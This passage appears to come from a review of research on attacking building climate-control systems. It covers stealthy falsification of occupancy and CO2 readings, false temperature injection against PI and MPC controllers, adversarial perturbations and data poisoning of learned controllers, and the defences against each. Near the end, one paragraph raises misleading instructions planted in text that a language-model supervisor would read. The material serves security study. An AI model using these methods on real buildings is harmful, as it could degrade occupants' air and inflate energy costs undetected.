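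The 1,283 ppm figure is the level after one ten-minute step. If the false count stays in place, the CO2 above the outdoor level eventually grows by a factor of 26/6, from 600 to 2,600 ppm, and the room settles near 3,000 ppm, the level at which people in the ventilation experiments reported headaches. At the model's emission rate of 0.012 litres of CO2 per person per second, the laboratory would pass 2,100 ppm within an hour. That rate is more than twice the one used for the classroom. At the classroom rate, CO2 would reach only about 1,600 ppm in the first hour, though the final level would be the same. The falsified sensor could show a steady 1,000 ppm throughout, because six people would produce that level with that airflow.

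Over the full year, an attacker with access to every zone could keep the laboratory above 1,900 ppm for almost 38% of the time it was occupied, and the entrances for about 4%. The financial damage was small. Falsifying the readings in every ten-minute interval of the year added at most $304 to the energy bill.

The amount an attacker could add depended heavily on which zones they could access. With access to only the entrances and the laboratory, the attacker could still add $192. With access to every zone except the laboratory, the attacker could add only $17, because the model assigns laboratory workers the most CO2 and heat, so fictitious people do the most damage there. With access to one zone, the attacker could add nothing, since any change to a single headcount breaks the total. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) gives the general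 rule for networks of pedestrian counters: each counter the attacker controls adds one independent way to falsify the counts undetected, and each independent conservation equation removes at most one. A building with a single headcount equation therefore blocks an attacker who controls one zone's count, but an attacker who controls two can still falsify them in one independent way.

Some of the published numbers contain errors. The maximum cost is higher when the attacker has access to the entrances and Warhol ($19.47) than when the attacker has access to those two zones plus a third ($17.14). This cannot be right, because the attacker could leave the third zone alone. In a second test, on a student-sized apartment, the paper reports 156 ppm of CO2 in the kitchen after an attack meant to raise it, which is far below the level in outdoor air. The paper's room size and emission rate give about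 1,540 ppm, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The basic finding still holds, and anyone can confirm it from the balance equation, but the exact costs are less reliable.

The method also becomes slow in larger buildings. With four zones, the solver took 1.6 seconds to find an attack or about a minute to prove that none existed. With 16 zones, it took one minute to find an attack or 40 minutes to prove that none existed. The time grew almost exponentially with the number of zones. A building with hundreds of rooms would need a simpler model or a separate analysis of each floor.

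### A detector that knows the residents' habits

BIoTA's checks compare each reading with the one ten minutes earlier. They would pass a report that someone entered the kitchen at 3 a.m. and stayed for five hours, as long as the CO2 and temperature readings agreed. In *SHATTER*, Haque, Ngouen and colleagues (2023) studied homes instead and added an anomaly detector trained on the residents' routines.

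For each person and room, the detector records the arrival time and length of every stay. When a month of stays is plotted with these two values as coordinates, the points form clumps. Someone who enters the bedroom at 10 p.m. might usually stay six to eight hours, for example. A clustering algorithm finds the clumps, and the software draws a straight-edged boundary around each one. Any reported stay that falls outside every boundary raises an alarm. Haque and colleagues tried two algorithms. DBSCAN discards isolated points as noise, while K-means assigns every point to a clump, so its boundaries enclose more unusual behaviour.

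This detector flagged between 60% and 100% of the attacks that BIoTA produced. Haque and colleagues then added the boundaries to the solver's constraints and had it search for a false minute-by-minute schedule of who was in which room. The kitchen was the costliest place to report a person. In the model, one person doing the most demanding task there adds 2.69 cents a minute to heating and cooling costs, compared with 0.13 cents in the bedroom. The attack therefore falsely reports the residents in the kitchen as often as their habits allow.

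In the first of two houses, the bill for a normal month was $244.69. BIoTA's attacks would have raised it to $775.83 if the house had only the simple checks. With the DBSCAN detector in place, the stealthy attacks raised it to $549.58. The detector removed about 43% of the added cost, but the attacker still more than doubled the bill. With K-means, the stealthy attacks raised the bill to $745.04, so that detector removed only 6% of the added cost. Yet K-means had mostly scored better than DBSCAN at catching BIoTA's attacks because, Haque and colleagues explain, those attacks lay so far from normal behaviour that even loose boundaries caught them. An attacker who knows the boundaries can use the extra room inside them.

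Higher costs than these are possible, because SHATTER solves ten minutes at a time and joins the pieces. The number of possible schedules for all 1,440 minutes of a day is far too large to search. A cruder method reports each person in the most expensive room for as long as the detector permits. Against the DBSCAN detector in the second house, it reached $307, compared with $300 for SHATTER. In the first house, it reached $518. An attacker can therefore do much of the damage without a sophisticated search, but does need to know the detector's boundaries.

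SHATTER also considers an attacker who switches on smart appliances in empty rooms while the false readings show them as occupied. In the first house, this added $124.93 a month when the attacker could falsify readings in all four zones, $117.42 with three and $33.74 with two. In the second house, the figures were $60.03, $31.91 and $4.91. These amounts cover only the extra cost of the appliances, so they do not show how much losing access to a zone weakens the whole attack.

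Haque and colleagues also built a model of the home at one twenty-fourth of its size, with small fans for ventilation and LED bulbs to represent the heat from people and appliances. In their example, one resident is showering and the other is napping, but the controller receives data showing both of them cooking. It cools the empty kitchen while the occupied rooms warm up. Energy use rose by 78%. This is the only physical test of an attack found by any of the three tools, and it demonstrates that false occupancy data can misdirect real airflow. But the test replayed only one hour of data, left out CO2, and used a box that leaked so much heat that the researchers had to fit a separate model of its behaviour, so the 78% increase is weak evidence of the effect on a full-sized home.

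### Replacing the solver with trial and reward

The ten-minute pieces can also lead a schedule that has looked safe for hours into a dead end, where the detector will not accept a longer stay in the current room or a move to any other. In 2025, *PEARL* (Haque, Rahman and colleagues) reported that SHATTER usually got stuck like this when it used the detector's true boundaries instead of straight-edged approximations. With full knowledge of the DBSCAN detector, SHATTER failed within the first five hours of the day for all four residents.

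PEARL uses reinforcement learning in place of the solver. The learner builds a day's schedule one step at a time, choosing which room to report next based on the current room, the arrival time and the length of the stay so far. Costly rooms earn a higher reward, and a dead end brings a large penalty. Over many simulated days, the learner learns to avoid choices that lead to dead ends hours later. Before training, the software deletes every combination of time, room and length of stay that would raise an alarm, about 97% of the total. In a test on one resident, the learner escaped the dead ends by its second round of training with this step, but never escaped them in 5,000 rounds without it.

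The price is the loss of the solver's guarantee. If PEARL finds no attack, one may still exist.

The table gives the monthly energy cost under each tool's attacks. Full knowledge means the attacker has all the data used to train the detector, and partial knowledge means about half of it. PEARL's figures are for the true boundaries and SHATTER's are for the straight-edged ones.

| Tool and detector | House A, full | House A, partial | House B, full | House B, partial |
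|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHATTER, DBSCAN | $550 | $461 | $300 | $133 |
| SHATTER, K-means | $745 | $361 | $455 | $434 |
| PEARL, DBSCAN | $810 | $656 | $419 | $320 |
| PEARL, K-means | $798 | $653 | $380 | $352 |

Losing half the data made PEARL's attacker 19% less effective in House A with DBSCAN. With less data, the attacker knows a narrower range of behaviour to be safe. Haque and colleagues give the example of a resident who enters the kitchen at 2 p.m. An attacker with the full data might see that a 40-minute stay is normal, but with half the data, anything over ten minutes might look suspicious. The attacker can still raise the bill a great deal with the shorter stays.

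PEARL did worse than SHATTER in House B whenever the detector used K-means. It also did slightly worse there with DBSCAN, at $285 against $300, when both tools used straight-edged boundaries and full knowledge. So neither tool reliably finds the most damaging attack.

Even PEARL's clear lead in House A is uncertain. Haque and colleagues report that PEARL's attacks cost about 50% more than SHATTER's, which matches the totals of $810 and $550. But PEARL's total appears to include the cost of switching on appliances, which SHATTER's leaves out. Adding SHATTER's own appliance cost raises its total to about $674 and cuts PEARL's lead to 20%. The normal monthly cost of House A also differs, at $173.40 in the PEARL work and $244.69 in the SHATTER work, although both use the same month of data from the same home. The two cost models must therefore differ, so the dollar totals are a poor basis for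 ranking the tools.

### What the attacker has to know and reach

All three tools assume an attacker who knows the size of each room, the CO2 and heat that each person gives off, the control algorithm and the detector. In the two home studies, the attacker also knows where the residents really are. PEARL's test of partial knowledge withholds half of the detector's training data from the attacker, but nothing else. None of the studies tests an attacker who has, for example, the wrong airflow for one room. That mistake could make the falsified CO2 readings disagree with the headcount and set off the simplest check.

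An intruder might learn some of this from inside the system. *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025), which applies a similar search to water networks, argues that an attacker doesn't need the operator's exact model if they can approximate the relevant parameters or obtain the operator's estimates for the sensors under attack. In a building, an intruder could use months of BMS records to work out how quickly CO2 falls at a given damper position. Of the four attackers described earlier, only an insider or a patient intruder is likely to manage this.

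Which rooms the attacker reaches matters more than how many. In PEARL's tests, an attacker active only in the afternoon raised the monthly cost to $511 with access to just the kitchen and bathroom, and to $512 with access to four zones. In BIoTA's office, the laboratory was similarly important. Securing the readings of one or two rooms could therefore remove much of the danger, but the rooms worth securing depend on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to raise the bill would target the kitchen, while one who wants to deprive people of air would choose the most crowded room.

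Only BIoTA searches for attacks that harm occupants. SHATTER and PEARL maximise only energy cost, which Haque and colleagues list as a limitation of PEARL. Those attacks send extra air to rooms that are often empty, and neither study reports how stale the air in occupied rooms becomes. It remains unknown how well a detector based on daily habits would limit an attack on air quality in an office, where people come and go less predictably than in a home.

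### Two homes and perfect sensors

The evidence about learned habits comes from four people. In *ARAS Human Activity Datasets in Multiple Homes with Multiple Residents*, Alemdar, Ertan and colleagues recorded two men in a 50 m² home and a married couple in a 90 m² home for 30 days each. Twenty simple sensors in each home registered events such as a door opening or someone sitting down, and the residents used a computer to log what they were doing. The homes had no CO2 sensors, so SHATTER and PEARL calculate all their air quality and energy figures instead of measuring them.

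The control system that SHATTER describes would also be hard to build in those homes. It tracks each resident from room to room by a radio tag. Alemdar and colleagues had decided against tags, partly for privacy and partly because they thought it unrealistic to expect people to carry them all the time. They grouped activities into six broad classes and tried to infer from the sensors alone what both residents were doing at once. They picked the right combination of activities out of 25 in the first home 61.5% of the time, and out of 20 in the second home 76.2% of the time. A detector working from such uncertain data would need wider boundaries to avoid constant false alarms, and wider boundaries would help the attacker.

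BIoTA makes a similar simplification by assuming that sensors have no errors, so its checks can require exact agreement. The commercial CO2 sensor that Sartini and colleagues tested was 154 ppm off before correction. A real building has to allow for such errors, and an attacker can hide a false reading within the allowance. Noise also usually makes concealment a matter of degree. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) models it this way, with an attacker who weighs the damage against the chance of detection.

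BIoTA, SHATTER and PEARL come from overlapping teams, so a result from an independent group is especially valuable. In *Sensor Attacks and Resilient Defense on HVAC Systems*, Tian, Sun and Qiao (2023) used a published set of 28 fault rules for air-handling units, 20 of which identify sensor errors. One rule raises an alarm if the supply air appears too warm relative to the room during cooling. Each rule includes a tolerance so that ordinary errors don't trigger it. When a unit is in cooling mode, some combinations of room and supply-air temperatures raise no alarm under the relevant rules, and the attacker chooses false readings from among them. Because the rules are public, the attacker doesn't have to steal them, but still needs a model of the building.

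The simulated building used model predictive control (MPC) to follow a power target set by the electricity grid. With accurate readings, its predicted power use typically missed the target by 0.92 kW. Under attack, the error grew to 9.76 kW, or 9.18 kW in a more detailed physical simulation. The attack triggered no fault rule, and the room stayed close to its 24 °C setpoint, so the occupants would have had no reason to complain.

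## Simulated attacks on controllers while they run

In the simulation by Tian and colleagues, the false readings misled a controller that plans ahead using a model of the building. Such a controller uses more readings than a simple thermostat loop and makes more calculations with each one, which could make it easier to mislead. But if its model is good, it can run for a while without a trustworthy sensor, unlike a simple loop. Researchers have attacked both kinds in simulated buildings, though seldom in the same building. Their results do not show that learned or optimising controllers are more fragile in general. The damage takes a different form with each kind, and a detail such as how often a valve may move can matter more than how the controller makes decisions.

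### One false temperature in a simple system

Cash, Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *On False Data Injection Attack against Building Automation Systems*, studied buildings whose devices communicate over KNX, a common protocol with weak security. On a test system at the University of Central Florida, they intercepted messages between a temperature sensor and its controller and changed the readings. They then simulated the effect on a 29,750 m³ space (about the volume of 150 of the classrooms described earlier) on a July day in Orlando. With accurate readings, cooling used 1,303.70 kWh between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m.

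One attack added a constant error to every reading. An error of 1 °C, for example, would make the controller hold the room at 21 °C instead of its 22 °C setpoint. Cash and colleagues call the extra power used by the fans, pump and chiller significant, but they show it only in charts. The supply air enters at 14 °C, so it warms by 8 °C in a 22 °C room and by 7 °C in a 21 °C room. Removing the same heat from the cooler room therefore takes at least 14% more air. Fan power rises with roughly the cube of airflow, so as a rough estimate it would increase by about half. Total energy use would rise by much less, because the chiller has to remove only slightly more heat.

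The other attack replaced every reading with a constant such as 22.005 °C, only 0.005 °C above the setpoint. This removes the feedback that normally ends the cooling. A PI controller's integral term keeps growing, so the cooling increases until the equipment reaches its limit, however cold the room gets. A constant bias is less dangerous because the controller still responds to the room's temperature and stops cooling at 21 °C.

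MPC might cope better with a frozen reading. It would calculate each new plan from 22.005 °C and schedule about as much cooling as the weather required. However, many practical MPC systems correct their model whenever readings differ from its forecasts, and that correction can build up as an integral term does.

To detect the attack, Cash and colleagues ignored the temperatures and looked at the timing of the messages. Equipment that intercepts and relays messages changes the intervals between them, even if it changes the readings only slightly. The detector compares the distribution of intervals in recent traffic, P, with the distribution in normal traffic, Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

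JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

M is the average of the distributions P and Q, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another. The result is 0 when P and Q are identical and can't exceed 1. A support vector machine, a standard classification algorithm, then used these values to identify which stretches of traffic came from an attack. It was right every time, even with only five minutes of traffic.

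That perfect score comes from one day of normal traffic and one day of attack on a single test system. With 30% of the data held back for testing, the one-hour version had only about 14 test cases. The algorithm was also trained and tested on traffic from the same interception equipment, so it might miss a faster relay. Timing checks, like encryption, don't help against sensor spoofing.

### PI and MPC in the same building

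*Vulnerability of Building Energy Management against Targeted False Data Injection Attacks* (Ge, Norouzi and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct comparison. The study simulated a five-room commercial building in winter, with a heat pump and underfloor heating, first under a PI controller and then under MPC. The attacker could shift one room's temperature reading by up to 5 °C in either direction. An optimisation program chose the shifts that would make the heat pump work hardest, given how the building stores and loses heat. Falsifying the south room's sensor did the most damage.

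| Result | PI, accurate | PI, attacked | MPC, accurate | MPC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared temperature error, south room (°C²) | 5.06 | 6.09 | 1.68 | 4.28 |
| Heat-pump electricity for three rooms over three months (kWh) | 3,099 | 3,089 | 3,297 | 4,067 |
| Estimated heat-pump life (years) | 15 | 15 | 15 | 13.21 |
| Valve operations, centre room | 33 | 980 | 16 | 15 |

Under MPC, the attack raised the heat pump's electricity use by 23% and cut its estimated life by 12%. Under PI, electricity use hardly changed, but a valve in the centre room operated almost thirty times as often. MPC normally kept the rooms closer to their setpoints because it responded more precisely to the readings, but this also gave the false reading more influence over the heat pump.

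The valve result is weaker evidence against PI control than it looks. Ge and colleagues explain that their MPC could change a valve only once every five minutes, while the PI controller had no such restriction. Adding a minimum interval between valve movements to a PI controller would probably give much the same protection.

Ge and colleagues write that the heat pump's life falls to 13.2 years after only three months of attack. But if wear depends on how much the pump runs, 23% more use for three months would shorten its life by about three weeks. To shorten it by almost two years, an attack would have to continue for much of the pump's life. One entry in the published results, 1,312.73 kWh for the west room, appears under both attacked PI and normal MPC and is probably a copying error. Without that room, the rise under MPC is still 23%.

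Even under attack, MPC kept all three listed rooms closer to their setpoints than PI did with accurate readings. This is partly because the PI controller was crude. It could switch the supply water and air between only two temperature levels, and its typical error in the south room was more than 2 °C even without an attack. The experiment doesn't show how MPC compares with a well-tuned conventional system.

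### Buildings that follow a power target

Some buildings earn money by adjusting their electricity use to suit the grid. In the system that Tian and colleagues simulated, the grid operator sends a new power target every five minutes, and the controller adjusts the airflow every 30 seconds to meet it. To choose an airflow, MPC has to predict how much power cooling the air will take. In their model this is

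P = k m (T_mix − T_supply)

where P is the power, m is the airflow, T_supply is the temperature of the cooled air and k is a constant that includes the chiller's efficiency. T_mix is the temperature of the air before cooling, which is 30% outdoor air and 70% air from the room.

Suppose it is 32 °C outdoors, 24 °C in the room and 16 °C in the supply duct. The mixed air is at 26.4 °C, and the chiller has to cool it by 10.4 °C. If the room sensor reads 2 °C high and the supply sensor 1 °C low, the controller calculates that the air needs 12.8 °C of cooling. It then chooses too little airflow, and the building uses 19% less power than the target. The worst attack that Tian and colleagues found kept power slightly above the target most of the time, with occasional deep dips.

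Their defence is a controller that assumes some of its readings are false. At each step it considers a range of probability distributions for the true and falsified temperatures, with averages close to the measured values and a limited spread. It then chooses the airflow that gives the smallest expected error under the worst of those distributions. The researchers did not plan for the most extreme readings the fault rules would allow, because the resulting controller would have been too cautious to use.

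This resilient controller cut the typical tracking error under attack from 9.76 to 2.64 kW, and a more detailed simulation gave 2.71 kW. Both figures are almost three times the 0.92 kW that standard MPC achieved with accurate readings. Each decision took about 6 seconds to compute, well within the 30 available. Tian and colleagues don't report the resilient controller's error with accurate readings, so it is unclear how much its caution worsens tracking in normal operation.

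The controller from Tian and colleagues reduced the error less when another team tested it against a different attack. In *Stochastic Tube-based Model Predictive Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Xiao, Chai and colleagues (2025) simulated a similar building with false readings of unlimited size. The tracking error was 15.29 with standard MPC, 11.75 with Tian's controller and 8.76 with Xiao's. Tian's controller removed 23% of the error, compared with over 70% in its own team's test, where the attacks were small enough to pass the fault rules.

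The newer design uses tube-based MPC. The controller plans a path for an idealised building and keeps the real one within a band, or tube, around that path. Errors that fit inside the band need no special response. To catch larger errors, the controller compares each reading with its earlier forecast. If the gap is too wide, it discards the reading and carries out the next step of a stored plan.

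The stored plan lasts for a fixed number of steps, five in the main example. Xiao and colleagues chose that number by assuming that attacks occur at random, with a 20% chance at each step, which makes a long run of large false readings very unlikely. A real intruder has no reason to pause between attacks. Once the stored steps run out, the published algorithm goes back to using the measured value, even if it is still false, so the design suits intermittent interference much better than a persistent attacker.

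MPC also depends on forecasts of weather, prices or demand, which a simple loop never uses. Li, Topcu and Chinchali (2022), in *Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control*, falsified the demand forecasts for a battery controlled by a grid operator. This raised the control cost, a mathematical penalty rather than a sum of money, by 8,500%. Such a percentage can be huge when the normal penalty is small. The study did not involve a building, but a building that gets its weather forecast from an outside service is vulnerable in a similar way.

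An attacker can also use an optimising controller against a building that has none. Sun (2024), in *Building Intelligence with Layered Defense Using Security-Constrained Optimization and Security Risk Detection*, describes an attack on a simulated building with ordinary PI control. The attacker intercepts the building's data, uses MPC to plan harmful commands and sends them to the equipment in place of the real ones. In one version total power rose by up to 55%, and in another the load changed 19 times as fast as normal. In both, the rooms stayed comfortable and no fault rule raised an alarm. This is possible because many combinations of airflow and cooling give the same room temperature, and some waste a lot of energy.

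This attack requires more access than the others because the intruder must falsify commands as well as intercept readings. It shows that simple control offers little protection once an intruder can replace its commands. Sun's report also covers the KNX and power-tracking work, which came from the same project, so these three studies are not independent.

### How an attacker calculates a perturbation

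An RL controller usually contains a neural network that turns a list of readings, s, into an action. An adversarial perturbation is a list of small changes, δ, to those readings. The attacker looks for

max L(s + δ), with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every reading i

L measures how bad the resulting action is for the building, and ε is the largest change the attacker will make to any one reading. Researchers often express ε as a fraction of the reading's normal range.

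A gradient-based attacker has a copy of the network and uses it to calculate how L responds to a slight change in each reading. Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024), in *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, give the simplest version as a single step:

δ = ε × sign(∇_s L)

∇_s L is the gradient, the list of those responses. The sign function keeps only whether each response is positive or negative, so every reading moves by the full ε in whichever direction makes the action worse. A stronger version takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one and trims any change that exceeds ε. Liu, Lee and Sarkar used 25 steps on simulated robots because further steps made no significant difference.

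This kind of attacker can move a controller's output further when the controller has many inputs. Suppose a controller has 31 inputs, and each moves the output by a tenth as much as the input itself moves. Changing one input by 3% of its range moves the output by 0.3%. Changing all 31 by 3%, each in the harmful direction, moves it by 9.3%. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move it by less than 2%. In a PI loop with one temperature sensor, small errors can't add up across inputs.

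A learned attacker is a second RL system. It receives the true readings, outputs a perturbation and earns a reward when the building's controller does badly. Gradient attacks usually treat each decision separately, but a learned attacker can find sequences of false readings whose effects build up over hours. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2026, notes that perturbations compound in this way, unlike a perturbation that fools an image classifier once.

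Both methods require control of many readings at once, and a gradient attack also requires a copy of the network or a good imitation. Someone with that much access could often switch equipment on and off directly, but false readings make the cause harder to find. Unlike data poisoning, they leave the trained network unchanged, so the controller behaves normally again once the readings are accurate.

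### Large and small attacks on a home battery

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Temperature Control in Buildings and Adversarial Attacks* (2021), a thesis from KTH in Stockholm, examined attacks on RL controllers for heating and cooling. The most detailed results for a building come from Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), who attacked an RL controller for one home's battery in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They used CityLearn, a simulator that runs on recorded data from homes in California. The controller receives 31 inputs, including weather, solar generation, electricity prices and forecasts, and decides every hour for a simulated year how to charge or discharge the battery.

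The results show how well the attack works but not how it would affect occupants, because a bad decision about a battery wastes electricity without making anyone cold. With accurate readings, the home used 12% less electricity than it would have without the controller.

Attacks that just tried to change the controller's decision succeeded about 99% of the time, but consumption rose only to between 0.91 and 0.93. Most of the new decisions were close to the old ones, such as charging slightly faster. To do more damage, Broda-Milian and colleagues trained another RL agent with the reward reversed, so that it learned the most wasteful action in each situation. They then calculated false readings that would make the home's controller take that action. Consumption rose to 3.27, almost four times the normal figure, and daily peaks more than tripled. But this attack had to change the readings about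 ten times as much as the other attacks did. It shifted temperature readings by several degrees at every step, which anyone who plotted them would notice.

Broda-Milian and colleagues also developed an attack that needs smaller changes to the readings. It tries only to switch the controller's decision between charging and discharging, regardless of the rate. They tested it on a controller trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common RL algorithm, and limited each change to 5% of a reading's range. The attack reversed 96% of the decisions and raised consumption to 1.24. An ordinary attack with the same limit reversed 27% and raised consumption to 1.02.

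To make the attack stealthy, the researchers reduced the limit to 3%, left the solar and time readings alone and ruled out impossible values such as negative sunlight. Consumption under SAC then rose by nearly 10%. That would cancel most of the controller's saving, but the home would still use slightly less electricity than with no controller. A statistical test could not distinguish the false readings from the true ones when it compared their overall distributions, which ignore the order of the readings. The same test clearly separated them when it compared changes from one hour to the next.

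Attacks had much less effect on a controller that used another common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and could choose only from 20 fixed rates of charging and discharging. The strongest attack that passed the statistical test raised consumption by about 3%. The fixed rates seem to explain most of the difference, because the same stealthy attack had about four times the effect on PPO with a continuous range of rates. However, the continuous version was hard to train and needed a different reward, so the two PPO controllers differed in more than their choice of rates. When not under attack, the controller with fixed rates performed almost as well as SAC. An on-off fan rule also has the advantage of a limited choice of outputs.

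An attacker without a copy of the network can train an imitation from records of the controller's readings and actions. Attacks based on the imitation worked, but they needed larger changes to the readings than attacks based on the network itself. Cancelling the controller's saving took changes of about 6% of each reading's range under SAC and 13% under PPO with fixed rates. Broda-Milian and colleagues found that changes above 3% were statistically detectable. Random noise had no significant effect even at 20%, so an RL controller can tolerate noisy sensors and still be vulnerable to calculated errors.

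### Training a controller to expect attacks

Adversarial training exposes a controller to false readings while it learns. Broda-Milian and colleagues used a method that alternates between training an attacker to mislead the current controller and training the controller to perform well under that attack. The method works with any RL algorithm.

The trained controller was almost immune to the kind of learned attacker it had practised against, and its performance fell less than the ordinary controller's under every other attack. But it used more electricity when its readings were accurate, so the ordinary controller still used less in total under some of the weaker attacks. Broda-Milian and colleagues advise against this training as a general defence for homes when attackers have a copy of the network. It was more useful against attackers working from an imitation of it, and they suggest it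 might suit a large energy store whose failure could affect the grid.

The practice attacks may have been too strong. They could change outdoor temperature by 16% of its range and electricity price by 52%, compared with 3% in the stealthy attack. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that overly strong attacks can make a task impossible to learn, while a controller learns little from attacks that are too weak. A controller trained against smaller changes might have kept more of its normal performance, but Broda-Milian and colleagues do not report such a test.

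Adversarial training also takes a lot of computing power. In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that this limits its use where resources are scarce. They add that more sophisticated attacks may defeat even well-defended neural networks. An owner would therefore have to pay for the training and accept somewhat higher bills every day, with no guarantee of protection.

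Another approach is to change what the controller earns rewards for. Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, compared four reward designs in controllers that use RL to adjust a conventional loop or MPC. They tested them on a nonlinear system under false data and blocked communications. The best combination of resilience and accuracy came from a reward based on

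V = e² + λI²

where e is the current error, I is the accumulated error and λ sets the weight of the accumulated part. The controller earns a reward only when V falls, so it gains nothing by correcting a brief error in a way that lets a longer one build up. Simpler rewards trained faster but were less robust.

The ranking is tentative because a controller scores well on one of the study's resilience measures only if it performs better after the attack than before it. The measure compares the error after recovery with the error before the attack, and a controller that returns exactly to its earlier accuracy scores zero.

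These controllers all take numbers as input. A language model that supervised a building might also read alarm messages, equipment names and maintenance notes, and an attacker who could write to any of these might insert misleading instructions. Experiments with small numerical changes can't show how such a system would respond to false text, or whether it would flag a reading that contradicted an operator's note.

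### What the simulations leave out

These experiments barely model the building's occupants. Tian and colleagues account for the risk of a complaint by keeping the predicted room temperature within a comfortable range, and the attack described by Sun has a similar restriction. Real occupants also notice draughts and noise. If a valve operated hundreds of times more than usual, they might call a technician long before it wore out. In the simulation by Cash and colleagues, nobody adjusts the thermostat during the twelve hours that the false temperature lasts.

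Many real buildings also have interlocks, which stop equipment or block a command when conditions become unsafe. One might shut down a fan before a coil freezes, and another might prevent a compressor from restarting too soon. If the interlock has its own sensor and wiring, a false reading elsewhere can't disable it. Interlocks and hard limits on the controller's commands would prevent some of the rapid changes in these simulations, but they would do little about a room 1 °C too cold or a heat pump that ran 23% more than it should.

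Other simplifications make the defences look better than they might be in practice. The resilient MPC controllers have accurate models of their buildings, but a real building changes as people move partitions, block vents and replace equipment. The controller then has to tolerate larger gaps between its forecasts and its readings. Real operators may also dismiss an odd reading as another sensor fault.

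The results are also a poor guide to air quality because these studies measure harm mainly by electricity use, power tracking, temperature or equipment wear. An RL controller that sets ventilation from CO2 and occupancy might respond to small, coordinated errors much as the battery controller did.

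## Experiments on poisoned training data

Poisoned training data can keep causing harm after the intrusion ends, unlike a false reading at run time. For example, an intruder might alter a week of stored records in March, and the building's software might use them to retune a controller in April. The controller could then supply the wrong amount of air all summer, even if the intruder is gone and a technician finds every sensor accurate.

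### Where a building takes in data

Engineers who commission a new system may vary the fan or heating output, record how the rooms respond and tune the controller using the results. Some repeat this periodically, and the learner in Ali and colleagues' hotel system is meant to retrain every night. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) argue in *Manipulating Machine Learning* that regular retraining makes poisoning easier because an attacker can keep submitting new data.

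A model that predicts tomorrow's electricity use learns from past meter readings and weather records. Occupants also supply data when they report through an app that they are too hot or too cold. If an RL controller's reward depends on those reports, a few people could teach it to overheat a whole floor by falsely reporting that they are cold. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists corrupting the reward among the common ways to attack RL training.

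A controller may also learn from other buildings' data. In federated learning, each site trains a model on its own records and sends only the changes to the model to a central server, which combines them. *Employing Federated Learning for Training Autonomous HVAC Systems* (2024) describes a controller for simulated data centres trained this way. In its test climate, Helsinki, the best version used 1.3% less energy than a conventional controller. Because the sites share a controller, bad data from any one site could affect all of them.

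### Tuning from false records at the KTH Live-In Lab

The most detailed poisoning experiment on a building's controller comes from KTH in Stockholm. *Data-Driven Control and Data-Poisoning attacks in Buildings* (Russo, Molinari and Proutiere, 2021) uses a detailed simulation of one apartment in the university's Live-In Lab, which is heated by warm air from the ventilation system. The researchers tuned a simple controller, similar to a PI controller but with three parameters, directly from recorded data, without a model of the apartment.

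The tuning method works backwards. The engineer first specifies how the room should respond, which here meant warming from 15 to 21 °C in about an hour. The software then calculates what target temperature would have produced the recorded temperatures in a room that responded that way, and how far the room was from that target at each moment. Finally, it looks for the controller that would have turned those errors into the commands on record. It does this by minimising

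J(θ, D) = (1/N) Σ [u_t − c_t(θ)]²

D is the dataset and N is the number of data points. u_t is the recorded airflow command at time t, and c_t(θ) is the command a controller with parameters θ would have given.

The attacker replaces D with a false dataset, D′, and solves a problem with two levels:

maximise J(θ′, D) over D′, where θ′ is the θ that minimises J(θ, D′),

with ‖U′ − U‖ ≤ δ_u and ‖Y′ − Y‖ ≤ δ_y

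U and Y are the recorded commands and temperatures, U′ and Y′ are the false versions, and δ_u and δ_y limit the total change to each. At the inner level, the engineer tunes the controller on the false data. At the outer level, the attacker chooses the false data so that the resulting controller fits the true data as badly as possible. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so Russo and colleagues used an algorithm that improves the false commands and the false temperatures in turn.

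The researchers collected the tuning data in a simulation of the empty apartment in winter, changing the airflow at random every nine minutes. In a well-designed test, the commands varied around 50% of full flow and almost always stayed between 0 and 100%. In a badly designed test, the variation was six times as wide, so about 62% of the commands would have fallen outside that range and the equipment ran fully on or fully off instead. They ran each design with 100 data points (15 hours of records) and with 1,000, simulating each of the four configurations 50 times. They then tested every resulting controller for two simulated weeks with one resident and a setpoint of 21 °C.

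Without poisoning, three of the configurations produced only good controllers, with typical errors of 0.08 to 0.13 °C. In the fourth, the badly designed test with 100 points, eight of the 50 controllers failed the researchers' standard, and six of those were off by about 5 °C.

Poisoning substantially degraded control, and the badly designed tests were more vulnerable to it. The well-designed test with 1,000 points was also affected, but the one with 100 points was affected less. Russo and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, and an engineer glancing at a chart of the records could easily miss them. In the example they plot, the changes were limited to 10% of the overall size of the recorded signal for commands and 20% for temperatures. Filtering had already removed the steady level, so these are percentages of the fluctuations, not of a temperature such as 20 °C.

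The advantage of the smaller dataset is not a good reason to tune on less data. The attacker's limit grew with the size of the dataset, so someone poisoning 1,000 points could change ten times as many values as someone poisoning 100, by the same typical amount. An attacker who could alter only a fixed number of points would probably do less damage to the larger dataset, because more genuine points would outweigh the false ones. When the test was badly designed, tuning on 100 points produced some very poor controllers even without an attacker.

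This attacker needs to see all the tuning data, know the response the engineer specified and be able to rewrite the records. A commissioning contractor or an intruder with access to the BMS could do that. Unlike the formal attacks on headcounts and CO2, this attack needs no model of the building, because the tuning data contain everything the calculation uses. A person standing near the thermostat could disturb the temperatures during the test but would not know the commands or be able to change them.

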